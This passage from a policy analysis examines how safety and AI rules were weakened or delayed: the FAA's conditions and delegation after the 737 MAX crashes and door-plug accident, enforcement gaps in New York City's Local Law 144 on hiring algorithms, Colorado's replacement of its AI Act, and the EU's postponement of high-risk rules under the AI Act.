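This time Congress asked for something in return, adopting conditions proposed by Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Boeing's home state of Washington, according to AirInsight. All MAX jets must get a system that provides a third source of angle-of-attack data, so that the plane no longer relies on only two physical sensors. Pilots must also be able to silence false stall and overspeed warnings, like those that distracted both crews in the crashes. Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) adds that pilots will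 no longer have to work through a long checklist when a sensor fails. Boeing must pay for the upgrades, and the FAA must brief Congress on progress every quarter.

The deadlines for these upgrades run from the FAA's certification of the MAX 10 on 20 October 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). Newly built MAX jets therefore need the upgrades from October 2027, and airlines may not fly any MAX without them from October 2029, nearly seven years after the exemption. If Boeing had cancelled the MAX 10, the deadlines would never have taken effect, but it had 1,555 orders for the plane and so had good reason to finish it.

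The exemption narrowed the law, and it is hard to call it a correction, since Boeing had known the date for two years and Congress learned little new. It is less clear whether passengers ended up less safe. The deadline set in 2020 would have affected only new designs, whereas the upgrades also reach the roughly 1,000 MAX jets that Boeing had delivered by the end of 2022. Passengers lost a more complete alerting system on two versions of the MAX, but will get a partial improvement on all versions after a long wait.

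### The door plug and the return of delegation

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. The NTSB found that Boeing had delivered the plane without the four bolts that should have held the panel in place.

This failure came from production, whereas MCAS was a design fault. It also shows the limits of taking certification work back from a manufacturer. The FAA had issued every MAX airworthiness certificate itself since 2019, so its own inspectors had cleared the Alaska Airlines jet. They could not see that the bolts were missing because the cabin wall covered the spot where they belonged.

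The FAA responded by capping production. It later sought $3.1 million in fines for the accident and other alleged violations, as Value the Markets' *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight* reports. That is a small fraction of the price of one 737, so the cap was probably a much stronger penalty. Since 2025 the agency has gradually relaxed its controls:

| When | What the FAA did |
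|---|---|
| 2019 | Took over airworthiness certificates for the MAX |
| 2022 | Took over those for the 787, because of production faults |
| January 2024 | Capped MAX production at 38 a month |
| May 2025 | Renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years |
| September 2025 | Let Boeing issue certificates for some MAX and 787 jets in alternate weeks |
| July 2026 | Returned all MAX and 787 airworthiness certificates to Boeing |
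| Summer 2026 | Allowed MAX production to reach 47 a month, after earlier increases |

When it announced the July decision, the FAA (2026) said that its inspectors and Boeing's had reached similar findings about the quality of the planes over eight months of alternating weeks. The agency added that its inspectors could now spend more time on earlier stages of production, where they are more likely to find a fault like the missing bolts. Funk (2026) reports in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* that the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, gave the same reasoning.

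The comparison is weaker evidence about rare faults. If Boeing cleared 150 jets in its own weeks and missed a dangerous defect in one of every 100, there would still be a 22% chance (0.99 to the power of 150) that all 150 were sound. Boeing also knew that the FAA was comparing the results, and it may be less careful once the FAA stops.

The FAA has been more cautious with design work, which is where MCAS went wrong. When it certified the MAX 7 in August 2026, the FAA (2026) said it had done or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and pilots' likely reactions. It also required a new engine anti-ice system, because the old one could overheat and weaken the structure around the engine inlet. Boeing had asked for a temporary exemption, but withdrew the request a few weeks after the door-plug accident. The FAA still has wide discretion over how much design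 work to delegate on the next aircraft, and Boeing's authorisation comes up for renewal in 2028.

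## New York City's law on hiring algorithms

The New York City Council passed Local Law 144, which covers automated hiring tools, in November 2021. When enforcement began in July 2023, New York became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. Boeing's employees checked much of their own company's work, but nobody doubted that the FAA's rules applied to the 737 MAX. Local Law 144 protects job applicants from discrimination by race and sex, which is less visible than a plane crash.

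### What the law requires

Under New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), an employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for a job or promotion in the city unless it meets three conditions:

- An independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year.
- The employer has published a summary of the results on its website.
- The employer has told candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use the tool and what the tool assesses.

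The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts separately.

The main figure in an audit is the *impact ratio*, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) gives an example of a tool that screens CVs:

1. The tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants, or 51.7%, the highest rate of any racial group.
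2. It selects 170 of 390 Black applicants, or 43.6%.
3. The impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.436 ÷ 0.517 = 0.84.

American employers commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning of possible discrimination, a convention known as the four-fifths rule. This tool passes, but it would have failed if it had selected nine fewer Black applicants. Auditors must also calculate ratios for combinations of race and sex, which can include very few people. The tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79, and one more selection would have raised that to 0.90. The city's rule therefore lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, if they explain why and report its numbers.

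Local Law 144 does not ban a tool for any audit result, however bad. One example from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" and has an impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. An employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool, though it might face a lawsuit under other discrimination laws.

### Six months without enforcement

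The Council set a start date of 1 January 2023 but left the details of the audit to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The department published its first draft rules in September 2022, more than ten months after the vote. On 9 December it postponed enforcement to 15 April 2023, citing the large number of public comments, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. It then issued a second draft, adopted final rules in April and postponed enforcement again, to 5 July.

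The Council did not have to vote on either postponement. The law took effect in January as written, but the department did not enforce it for six months. Judged by the law's original aim, the delay was partly a correction, because employers could not sensibly commission an audit before they knew what it had to calculate. But employers did not need any formula to tell applicants about a tool, so the department could have enforced that duty much sooner.

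### How an employer can stay outside the law

The statute covers tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making", a phrase the Council never defined. The department's rule limits the phrase to three situations: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. The first draft of the rule also covered using the output to "modify" a conclusion, but the second draft dropped that word. Under the final wording, a recruiter can move a candidate from third place to eighth after seeing a score, and the employer can argue that this did not overrule a conclusion.

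The table applies both texts to some invented hiring processes.

| How the employer uses the score | Statute's words alone | Department's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Automatically rejects everyone below a cut-off | Covered | Covered |
| Score counts for 40%, interview 30%, experience 30% | Covered | Covered |
| Score counts for 30%, interview 35%, experience 35% | Probably covered | Not covered |
| Two automated scores count for 50% each | Covered | Apparently not covered, since neither outweighs the other |
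| Recruiter sees the score and weighs it informally | Probably covered | Depends on how the employer describes the process |

Two employers can therefore use the same software while only one needs an audit. An employer that wants to avoid the law can give the score slightly less weight or describe its process differently, and it does not have to submit that description to anyone.

The rule also eased the duty to notify candidates. The statute requires employers to notify "each such employee or candidate", but the department lets them post a general notice on the jobs page of their website. Under its June 2023 guidance, the notice need not mention a particular job. Once it has been up for ten business days, the employer can screen applicants for any later vacancy without waiting. This helped large employers such as the hospital group NYU Langone Health, which had complained that the waiting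 period would delay hiring. It had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posts in one year. Candidates may ask for an alternative selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one.

Some changes strengthened the law. The second draft barred auditors with a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The final rule covered more kinds of software because the department dropped a technical condition about how developers had refined the tool.

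All of this happened in public. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* lists 19 online comments on the second draft, including submissions from the software company Workday, an association of human resources managers, a corporate law firm, the New York Civil Liberties Union and companies that sell bias audits. Anyone could have seen that the word "modify" had been removed, but few job applicants were likely to be reading the drafts.

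One commenter gave a good reason for not burdening software too heavily. Recruiters often reject a CV after a ten-second glance, he wrote, and leave no record of why. If employers must audit algorithms but not people, some may go back to human screening, which is more biased and harder to check. This supports making audits cheap, or auditing human decisions too. It does little to support a test based on how much weight the score carries, because a biased score can harm many people even if it counts for only 30% of each decision.

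### The search for audits

*Null Compliance* (2024) describes the first months of enforcement. For the study, 155 students visited the websites of 391 employers as if looking for a job and recorded whether they could find an audit or a notice. They found audits for 18 employers (5%) and notices for 13 (3%).

These numbers look terrible, since surveys suggest that hiring software is widespread. But the study does not conclude that 95% of the employers broke the law, because an outsider cannot tell whether an employer uses a tool that the law covers. The authors call this problem "null compliance". They list seven possible explanations for a missing audit or notice, only some of which would be violations:

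| Possible explanation | Is the employer breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no automated tool | No |
| It uses one but has never heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It has decided that its tool is not covered | Depends on whether it is right |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit but keeps it private to reduce legal risk | Yes |
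| It sends the notice by email or post | No |
| It has posted the documents somewhere hard to find | Possibly, since the rule requires a "clear and conspicuous" place |

Employers have a motive to keep an audit private. The study puts the maximum fine for not publishing one at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day. A discrimination case can cost much more, and a published audit could help the plaintiff. If the chance of a fine were a hypothetical 1%, the expected fine would be under $5,500 a year.

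This also makes the published results hard to interpret. Nearly all the audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may be fairly even-handed, or employers with worse results may have withheld them or decided that the law did not apply.

A later search found more audits, but still not many. In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick and colleagues collected all the audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116. The audits were very hard to find, partly because the city keeps no central register.

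### Waiting for complaints

The department mostly waited for people to complain. That works reasonably well against shops that overcharge, because customers can see the price, but a rejected applicant usually doesn't know whether software scored them or how much the score counted.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit (report 2024-N-6) of how the department enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller judged the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The auditors called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer instead.

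People filed few real complaints under the law. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports "very few", and *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post by an IT company, reports two in two years. The blog post is a weak source, but its count is consistent with the foundation's description.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies on its own initiative and found one problem. The auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the companies' audits, the independence of the people who did them, the data, and how companies posted the results. All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published an audit, so they were probably among the more careful ones, and the review could not catch employers that had published nothing.

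*Null Compliance* argues that the department relies on complaints because the law gives it no power to investigate proactively. The Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely used it. The Comptroller's reading seems better, since nothing in the statute makes enforcement depend on a complaint, and the department did not need one to review the 32 companies.

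The department had already given the Council its own explanation in June 2025. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) said that the agency was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination, and that the administration in office when the law passed had provided no new resources. She called its approach "education-first". But the city's technology office had agreed to help assess tools, and the Comptroller found that the department seldom asked for that help.

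In its reply to the audit, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Timko and Schmidt report that it accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff, review bias audits more thoroughly and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had found. The department's confidence is hard to trust because it turned down the work that would test it. Timko and Schmidt's firm sells bias audits and benefits from predictions of stricter enforcement, but their account of these refusals does little to serve that interest.

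### What changed in 2026

The duties themselves appear unchanged. In August 2026, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's official page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, mentioned no amendment and still carried a note that enforcement "will begin" on 5 July 2023. It also explained what people can report and linked to an online complaint form. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools, as defined in 2021, affect the city's own employees. It does not change private employers' duties.

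The department's leadership and resources have changed more. Mayor Zohran Mamdani put Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, in charge of it. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and lists algorithmic decision-making among its early priorities. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine appeared at a Council hearing on AI in October, days after he stressed enforcing existing laws in a speech.

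The department has shown that it can act without waiting for complaints. In February it announced compliance warnings to 56,000 employers under a different law, on time off work (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Announces Major Expansion of Protected Time Off*, 2026). It is less clear how far the department will extend this approach to hiring tools. In August the Washington Legal Foundation was still warning employers that enforcement could tighten "if" the department carried out the Comptroller's recommendations.

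### How much the Council had already given away

Most of the failure probably came from the law as the Council passed it. The Council assigned a technical subject to an agency that lacked the expertise and received no extra money. The law created no register and placed no duties on the vendors that build the tools and hold much of the data, though a city has little power over companies based elsewhere. It also set no limit on bias, so even with perfect enforcement, an employer could have published an impact ratio of 0.33 and changed nothing.

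The delay did the least harm of the later decisions because it ended after six months. The narrow definition has no end date, and it gives any employer that stays silent a plausible excuse. But a broader definition would have removed only one of the seven explanations for a missing audit. The students still couldn't have told an employer that had no tool from one that was hiding its results. To fix that, the Council would have had to require every large employer to file a short statement of which tools it uses, if any, and how much they count, so that failing to file would itself have been a violation.

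The Council's wording also made the department's rule hard to challenge in court, because "substantially" leaves an agency plenty of room for interpretation. By contrast, the D.C. Circuit struck down the Bush administration's exemption for old power plants because Congress had written "any physical change". Colorado's legislature took a risk similar to the Council's when it made its AI Act depend on whether a tool was a "substantial factor" in a decision.

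The law also lacked a defender like the insurers who fought for airbags. Rejected applicants are scattered and mostly unaware of the tools. The law created an industry of bias auditors, an example of policy feedback, and some of them commented on the draft rules. Auditors would earn more if the law covered more employers, but they also depend on those employers for work, which may make them reluctant to demand tougher enforcement. They have less reason to defend Connecticut's 2026 law. According to the Washington Legal Foundation, it draws on New York's but requires employers to disclose their tools rather than audit them.

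## Colorado's AI Act, repealed before it took effect

New York's law makes employers measure the bias in their hiring tools but lets them keep using a biased one. In May 2024 Colorado passed a more ambitious law, SB 24-205, usually called the Colorado AI Act. It would have required companies to take reasonable care that their AI did not discriminate in hiring, lending, housing and several other fields, and no other state had passed anything so broad. Those duties never took effect, because the legislature postponed them in 2025 and then replaced the act in May 2026 with a narrower law, SB 26-189, which is due to apply from 1 January 2027.

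### What the 2024 act would have required

The act covered "high-risk" AI systems, which make a *consequential decision* about someone or are a substantial factor in one. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) lists eight areas for these decisions: education, jobs, loans, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. Developers (who build the systems) and deployers (who use them) had to take reasonable care to protect people from *algorithmic discrimination*, which is unlawful treatment or impact that disfavours a person or group.

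"Reasonable care" is vague, so the act set out steps that would create a presumption that a company had met the standard. They appear in the official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A landlord that used software to score rental applicants, for example, would have had to:

1. run a risk-management programme for the software;
2. complete an impact assessment, and check every year that the software was not discriminating;
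3. tell applicants about the software, let them correct wrong data, and let rejected applicants appeal to a human if that was technically feasible;
4. publish a statement about the systems it used and how it managed their risks;
5. report any discrimination it discovered to the attorney general within 90 days.

The software's developer had to give the landlord the information needed for the impact assessment, and had its own duties to publish and report. Only the attorney general could enforce the act, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

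### Two years of second thoughts

The bill passed four weeks after it was introduced, by 41 votes to 22 in the House and 28 to 7 in the Senate. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it with reservations and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, as the National Law Review reported. A month later Polis, Senate sponsor Robert Rodriguez and Attorney General Phil Weiser, who would enforce the law, announced that they wanted to revise it, which gave companies reason to expect a different law.

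Attempts to amend the act failed in the regular session of 2025. That May, Polis, Weiser, Denver's mayor and three of Colorado's members of Congress asked the legislature to delay it until January 2027. Polis then called a special session for August, partly to deal with the act. That month, Weiser called the act "really problematic". xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) quotes this remark and several similar ones. The legislature left the act's duties unchanged but delayed its start from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

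The five-month delay moved the law's start date past the end of the 2026 regular session in May. On the original schedule, companies would have been complying for about three months when legislators voted on a replacement. The delay gave opponents another chance to change the law before anyone depended on it.

### The lawsuit and federal pressure

xAI, which develops the AI model Grok, sued on 9 April 2026. It argued that the act violated free speech by pressuring the company to change Grok's answers, was too vague, and regulated conduct outside Colorado. It also objected that the act's definition of discrimination exempted efforts to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", so that the state was banning some discrimination and approving the rest.

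The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side two weeks later. In a passage quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, it argued that companies facing liability would adjust their systems until the differences between groups disappeared, which would itself mean treating people according to race or sex. Any law that makes firms monitor group outcomes could plausibly create that pressure. But the act covered only "unlawful" treatment or impact, so it relied heavily on existing ideas of discrimination. The legislature could have answered part of xAI's complaint by deleting the diversity exemption, but satisfying the Justice Department would have been harder, because the department objected to the monitoring at the centre of the act. No court has ruled on either argument.

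The Justice Department's intervention in the lawsuit over Colorado's law was the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law under President Trump's December 2025 executive order, according to the National Law Review. The order set up an AI Litigation Task Force, and the administration followed it with a framework for national legislation in March 2026, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the administration has to persuade a court or Congress to do it, although the prospect of a federal lawsuit may be enough to make a state reconsider.

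Republicans in Congress had also tried to pass a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Polis supported the moratorium, while Weiser and 39 other attorneys general opposed it, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which campaigns for privacy and civil rights.

The rewrite began before the lawsuit. Polis had wanted changes since 2024. He released draft language for a replacement in March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). The lawsuit may have helped to finish the rewrite, though. The court halted enforcement on 27 April, and legislators introduced SB 26-189 on 1 May. Both chambers had passed the bill by 9 May, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), and Polis signed it on 14 May.

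The federal campaign continued after the repeal. In July, two months after Colorado dropped its ban on algorithmic discrimination, Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a new federal proposal still singled out the ban.

### The two laws compared

The new law covers "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences a consequential decision. The table compares its main provisions, taken from the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, with those of the 2024 law.

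| Provision | 2024 act | 2026 act | Route of weakening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against discrimination | Developers and deployers | Removed | Lighter duties |
| Risk programme, impact assessment, annual review | Deployers | Removed | Lighter duties |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | Removed | Lighter duties |
| Public statement about systems and their risks | Developers and deployers | Removed | Lighter duties |
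| Information from developer to deployer | Enough for an impact assessment | Intended uses, types of training data, known limits, instructions | Lighter duties |
| Notice before a decision | Company notifies the person | Kept, but a prominent public notice is enough | Lighter duties |
| Correction of personal data | Yes | Kept, though not for opinions, predictions or scores | Little change |
| Human review of an adverse decision | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable, with standards for the reviewer | Some weakening, some strengthening |
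| Fields covered | Eight | Seven, without legal services, and with most health care bodies exempt | Narrowing |
| Chance to fix a violation | A defence for firms that followed a recognised framework and corrected their own violations | 60 days after a notice, until 2030 | Lighter duties |
| Start date | 1 February 2026, then 30 June | 1 January 2027 | Postponement |

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes the rights to correction and human review as new, but the 2024 act already had both. The 2026 act defines human review in more detail. The reviewer must have training and the authority to overrule the decision, must consider the relevant evidence, and may not simply default to the software's output. But a company can now refuse a review because of its cost, whereas the 2024 act made an exception only when a review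 wasn't technically possible.

The most important change is that nobody has to look for discrimination any more. The tool in the New York example selects Asian women at a third of the rate of the most favoured group. A Colorado employer using such a tool would have been expected to find this disparity in its annual review and report it under the 2024 act. Under the 2026 act, each rejected woman gets a plain-language explanation within 30 days and can ask for a review, but she sees only her own case. If such a tool wrongly rejected 1,000 people and 5% of them asked for a review, even a perfect reviewer would help only 50.

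The new law narrowed some exemptions and widened others. The 2024 act treated banks and credit unions as compliant if regulators already examined them under suitable rules on AI. The new law has no such clause, and only lets lenders combine its notices with ones that federal law already requires. But it exempts most health care organizations and their contractors from nearly all requirements except those covering decisions about their own staff. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) says accommodations for health care, insurers, creditors and schools were absent or underdeveloped in the earlier act. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that the new law also applies to small companies and nonprofits.

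Some parts of the new law are stronger. The attorney general must write rules on explanations, correction and human review by 1 January 2027, whereas the 2024 act only allowed such rules. Developers and deployers cannot use contracts to shift liability for their own discrimination to each other. The threshold for coverage is also lower than New York's. A Colorado employer would struggle to call a hiring score trivial if it counted for 30% of the decision, but New York's rule can leave such a score uncovered.

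### Retreat or repair

EPIC considers the new law a retreat. It lists the duties the legislature removed and says that many of the industries likely to use such tools are exempt. Davis Wright Tremaine, which advises businesses, largely agrees about what was removed but calls those requirements "burdensome". The two disagree mainly about whether the law should have been weakened.

PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) argues that the law now focuses on the real-world outcomes of AI instead of the technology. This is true in that most of a person's rights begin with an adverse decision. But the description is odd because the law no longer requires anyone to check outcomes across groups.

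The replacement's supporters are better evidence that it was meant as a repair. Rodriguez sponsored both laws, and the 2024 House sponsors, Brianna Titone and Manny Rutinel, also put their names to the second. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports broad bipartisan support. Legislators who had written the first act to protect applicants and tenants presumably didn't want to abandon them. But they voted under pressure, with the first act due to take effect in seven weeks, a governor who wanted changes and a federal lawsuit pending, so their votes do not prove that they preferred the new text.

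Some of the changes look like corrections. xAI argued that Grok was a high-risk system because recruiters could use it to screen CVs and mortgage brokers could use it in underwriting. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot can hardly assess bias in every use customers invent. The 2026 act exempts a chatbot if nobody markets or intends it for consequential decisions and its terms of use forbid using it for them. An employer who used it to reject applicants anyway would probably still be covered, since the employer intended the forbidden use. This is a sensible division of responsibility, although a developer can now avoid most of its duties by forbidding these uses in its terms, which it has little reason to enforce.

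The other changes are harder to defend as corrections. The original act aimed to prevent discrimination, but the law no longer requires companies to prevent it. No new evidence from practice supported the change, because the duties had never applied, and Polis had raised his main objections before he signed the first act. Colorado's general anti-discrimination law still covers decisions made with AI, and the new act confirms this, but victims could already use that law in 2024. The replacement mostly weakened the law, though it also fixed a few real problems. It was passed unusually openly, with legislators voting on the record and Polis making it one of the first bills he signed after the session.

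### A law that had not yet made friends

Colorado's act had no time to win supporters through policy feedback. No applicant had yet received a notice or won an appeal, so no one stood to lose a benefit they had used. Probably few companies had bought compliance software and wanted their competitors to bear the same cost, because Polis's signing letter had given everyone a reason to wait. By contrast, when NHTSA repealed its passive restraint rule in 1981, carmakers had already spent much of the money needed to comply, and insurers could calculate what they would lose.

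Disagreement among its critics may partly explain why the act survived the 2025 regular session and then the special session with only a new effective date. Businesses that use AI and the companies that build it had opposite interests in who should be liable for a discriminatory decision. Polis's draft in March 2026 proposed an answer, and once the new bill divided liability according to fault, this obstacle to replacing the act was mostly gone. National groups such as EPIC objected to the result, but the people the act was meant to protect were as hard to organise as New York's job applicants.

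### Rules and litigation in late 2026

Weiser's office published draft rules on 11 August. The rules set detailed standards for when AI "materially influences" a decision and for what counts as meaningful human review, according to the law blog Byte Back (2026). A revised draft followed on 6 October and a public hearing on 26 October. EPIC and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules. Business groups asked for more time, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted at least 12 months after the final rules (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*).

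The office kept the January date but said it would focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw objected that such a statement is not binding. The final rules had apparently not come out by late November. The legislature had also given the office only $46,190 for the first fiscal year, assuming the law would require 0.4 of an extra full-time employee. The law was due to be in effect for only six months of that year, but this is still very little money to enforce a law that covers companies of every size in seven fields.

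The court order from April may matter more than either. In *Minute Order* (Chung, 2026), a federal magistrate judge approved an agreement that stops Weiser from enforcing the 2024 act or any replacement passed in the same session. The agreement covers all violations up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, and its wording does not limit it to xAI. The company has 28 days after "final adoption of rulemaking" to file that request. Davis Wright Tremaine took the deadline to be 11 June, 28 days after Polis signed the new law, but the docket showed no request as of 16 November, which suggests that the parties are waiting for the rules.

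Suppose the attorney general adopts final rules on 31 December, xAI files on 28 January 2027, and the judge rules on 28 May. Even if xAI lost, Weiser's office could never penalise a violation from before 12 June. Companies would have a legal duty from 1 January, but for more than five months the only official who can enforce it would have agreed not to. If the final rules are late, the duties still begin on 1 January, and the period without enforcement grows longer.

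## The EU AI Act and its 2026 amendments

Colorado replaced its AI law before any company had to obey it. The European Union has kept nearly all the text of its AI Act but postponed the largest part, the rules for "high-risk" systems, by 12 to 16 months. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, also changed dozens of other provisions and made a few of them stricter. EU legislators justified the delay by pointing out that the standards and authorities needed to apply the rules were late, which explains some of the amendments much better than others.

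### Rules that waited for standards

The AI Act, passed in June 2024, bans a few uses of AI, requires labels on AI-generated content and sets duties for the makers of general-purpose models. Its most detailed rules cover two kinds of high-risk system. Employers, schools, banks and police forces use *stand-alone* systems to make or support decisions about people. The other kind is built into products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts.

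| Part of the act | Original date | Date after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| First bans, AI literacy | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Marking AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on sale |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

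The high-risk requirements are broad. A developer must manage risks, check its training data, let humans oversee the system and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Turning this into something a company can follow takes several steps:

1. European standards bodies write methods and tests for each requirement.
2. If a developer follows the official standards, authorities presume that it complies.
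3. Most developers of stand-alone systems then check their own work. For many products and some biometric systems, an outside organisation called a *notified body* has to do it.
4. National authorities approve the notified bodies and supervise the market.

Nearly every step in putting the act into effect ran late. The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, but the standards bodies missed that date, partly because legislators did not finish the act until a year after the request. Many countries missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities. The Commission missed its February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, and iubenda's *Parliament adopts the AI Omnibus* reports that the Commission extended a consultation on the subject to 23 July.

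These delays make each other worse. For example, a company that makes biometric identification software can check its own product only if it follows official standards. If those standards aren't ready, the company needs a notified body to check the product, and it may not find one.

But the act never required standards to be in place before its rules applied. A company can show that it complies without them, though this costs more and leaves it less sure of the result. The act also lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself when standards are late. The adopted text of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) lists the lack of common specifications among the reasons for delay, so the Commission could have fixed part of the problem itself.

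### From proposal to publication

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked the European Commission for a two-year pause for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The Commission refused, but on 19 November its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed a pause for high-risk systems.

The proposal was part of a much larger programme to simplify EU law. National leaders called for a "simplification revolution" in November 2024. Since February 2025, the Commission has put forward ten "omnibus" packages on subjects from chemicals to farming, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS.

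Parliament adopted its position on 26 March 2026 by 569 votes to 45. Negotiators had expected a deal with the Council, which represents national governments, in late April, but Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that they could not agree on how to treat the product safety laws listed in the act. They reached a deal on 7 May. Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later, six days before the original start date for stand-alone systems.

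By June, support in Parliament had fallen to 423 votes in favour, with 57 against and 174 abstentions. HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* shows that 135 of the abstentions came from three groups on the right, while most of the votes against came from The Left and from members without a group. Most Greens voted in favour. *AI Omnibus* (Szczepanski, 2026) adds that French liberals and socialists largely abstained. The abstentions are therefore poor evidence that members thought the amendments weakened the act too much, because some abstainers may have wanted to weaken it further.

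### A trigger or a fixed date

The Commission proposed tying the start of the rules to its own formal confirmation that standards or other support were ready. Stand-alone systems would have had to comply six months after that decision, and AI in products after 12 months. If the Commission never gave that confirmation, the rules would still have started on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products.

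Parliament and the Council rejected the trigger and kept only the final dates. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a republished press release, gives Parliament's reason as "predictability and legal certainty". Fixed dates do help companies, which can hardly plan around a decision that might come in any month. But these dates are also the latest the Commission's proposal allowed. If the Commission had confirmed on 1 December 2026 that everything was ready, the rules would have applied under its proposal to stand-alone systems from 1 June 2027, six months before their fixed date, and to products eight months before theirs.

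It is doubtful that the trigger would have brought the rules in sooner. Engineers at the affected companies do much of the work on standards, and under the trigger their employers could have gained time if that work went slowly. There is no good evidence that anyone stalled on purpose, but rewarding delay would have been unwise. The fixed dates remove this incentive as long as companies believe the dates will hold.

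Companies have some reason to doubt the new dates. The original August 2026 date was in a sense a hammer provision, because companies would have faced strict duties without the standards that make compliance manageable. But the penalty would have fallen on companies, not on the standards bodies and public authorities whose lateness caused the problem. Legislators then removed the penalty by moving the date. The new preamble says the Commission "should ensure" that support is ready in time, but preambles do not create duties, and the Commission faces no consequences if it is late again.

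### Systems sold during the delay

A delay usually causes a one-time loss of protection, but a clause in the AI Act makes the loss last longer. The Act's high-risk rules do not apply to systems already on the market when the rules start, unless the developer significantly changes the design. The omnibus kept this exemption and moved its cut-off to the new dates. According to the omnibus's preamble, a company that has lawfully sold a single copy before the cut-off can keep selling the same model afterwards.

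Under the original dates, a developer that first put a hiring tool on sale in November 2027 would have had to meet every high-risk requirement. Now it could still be selling that tool in 2035 without meeting any of them, as long as it doesn't change the tool significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Developers also update software often, and many updates will probably count as significant changes. Still, a company has a reason to launch before the cut-off and then avoid significant changes, including ones that would make the system safer.

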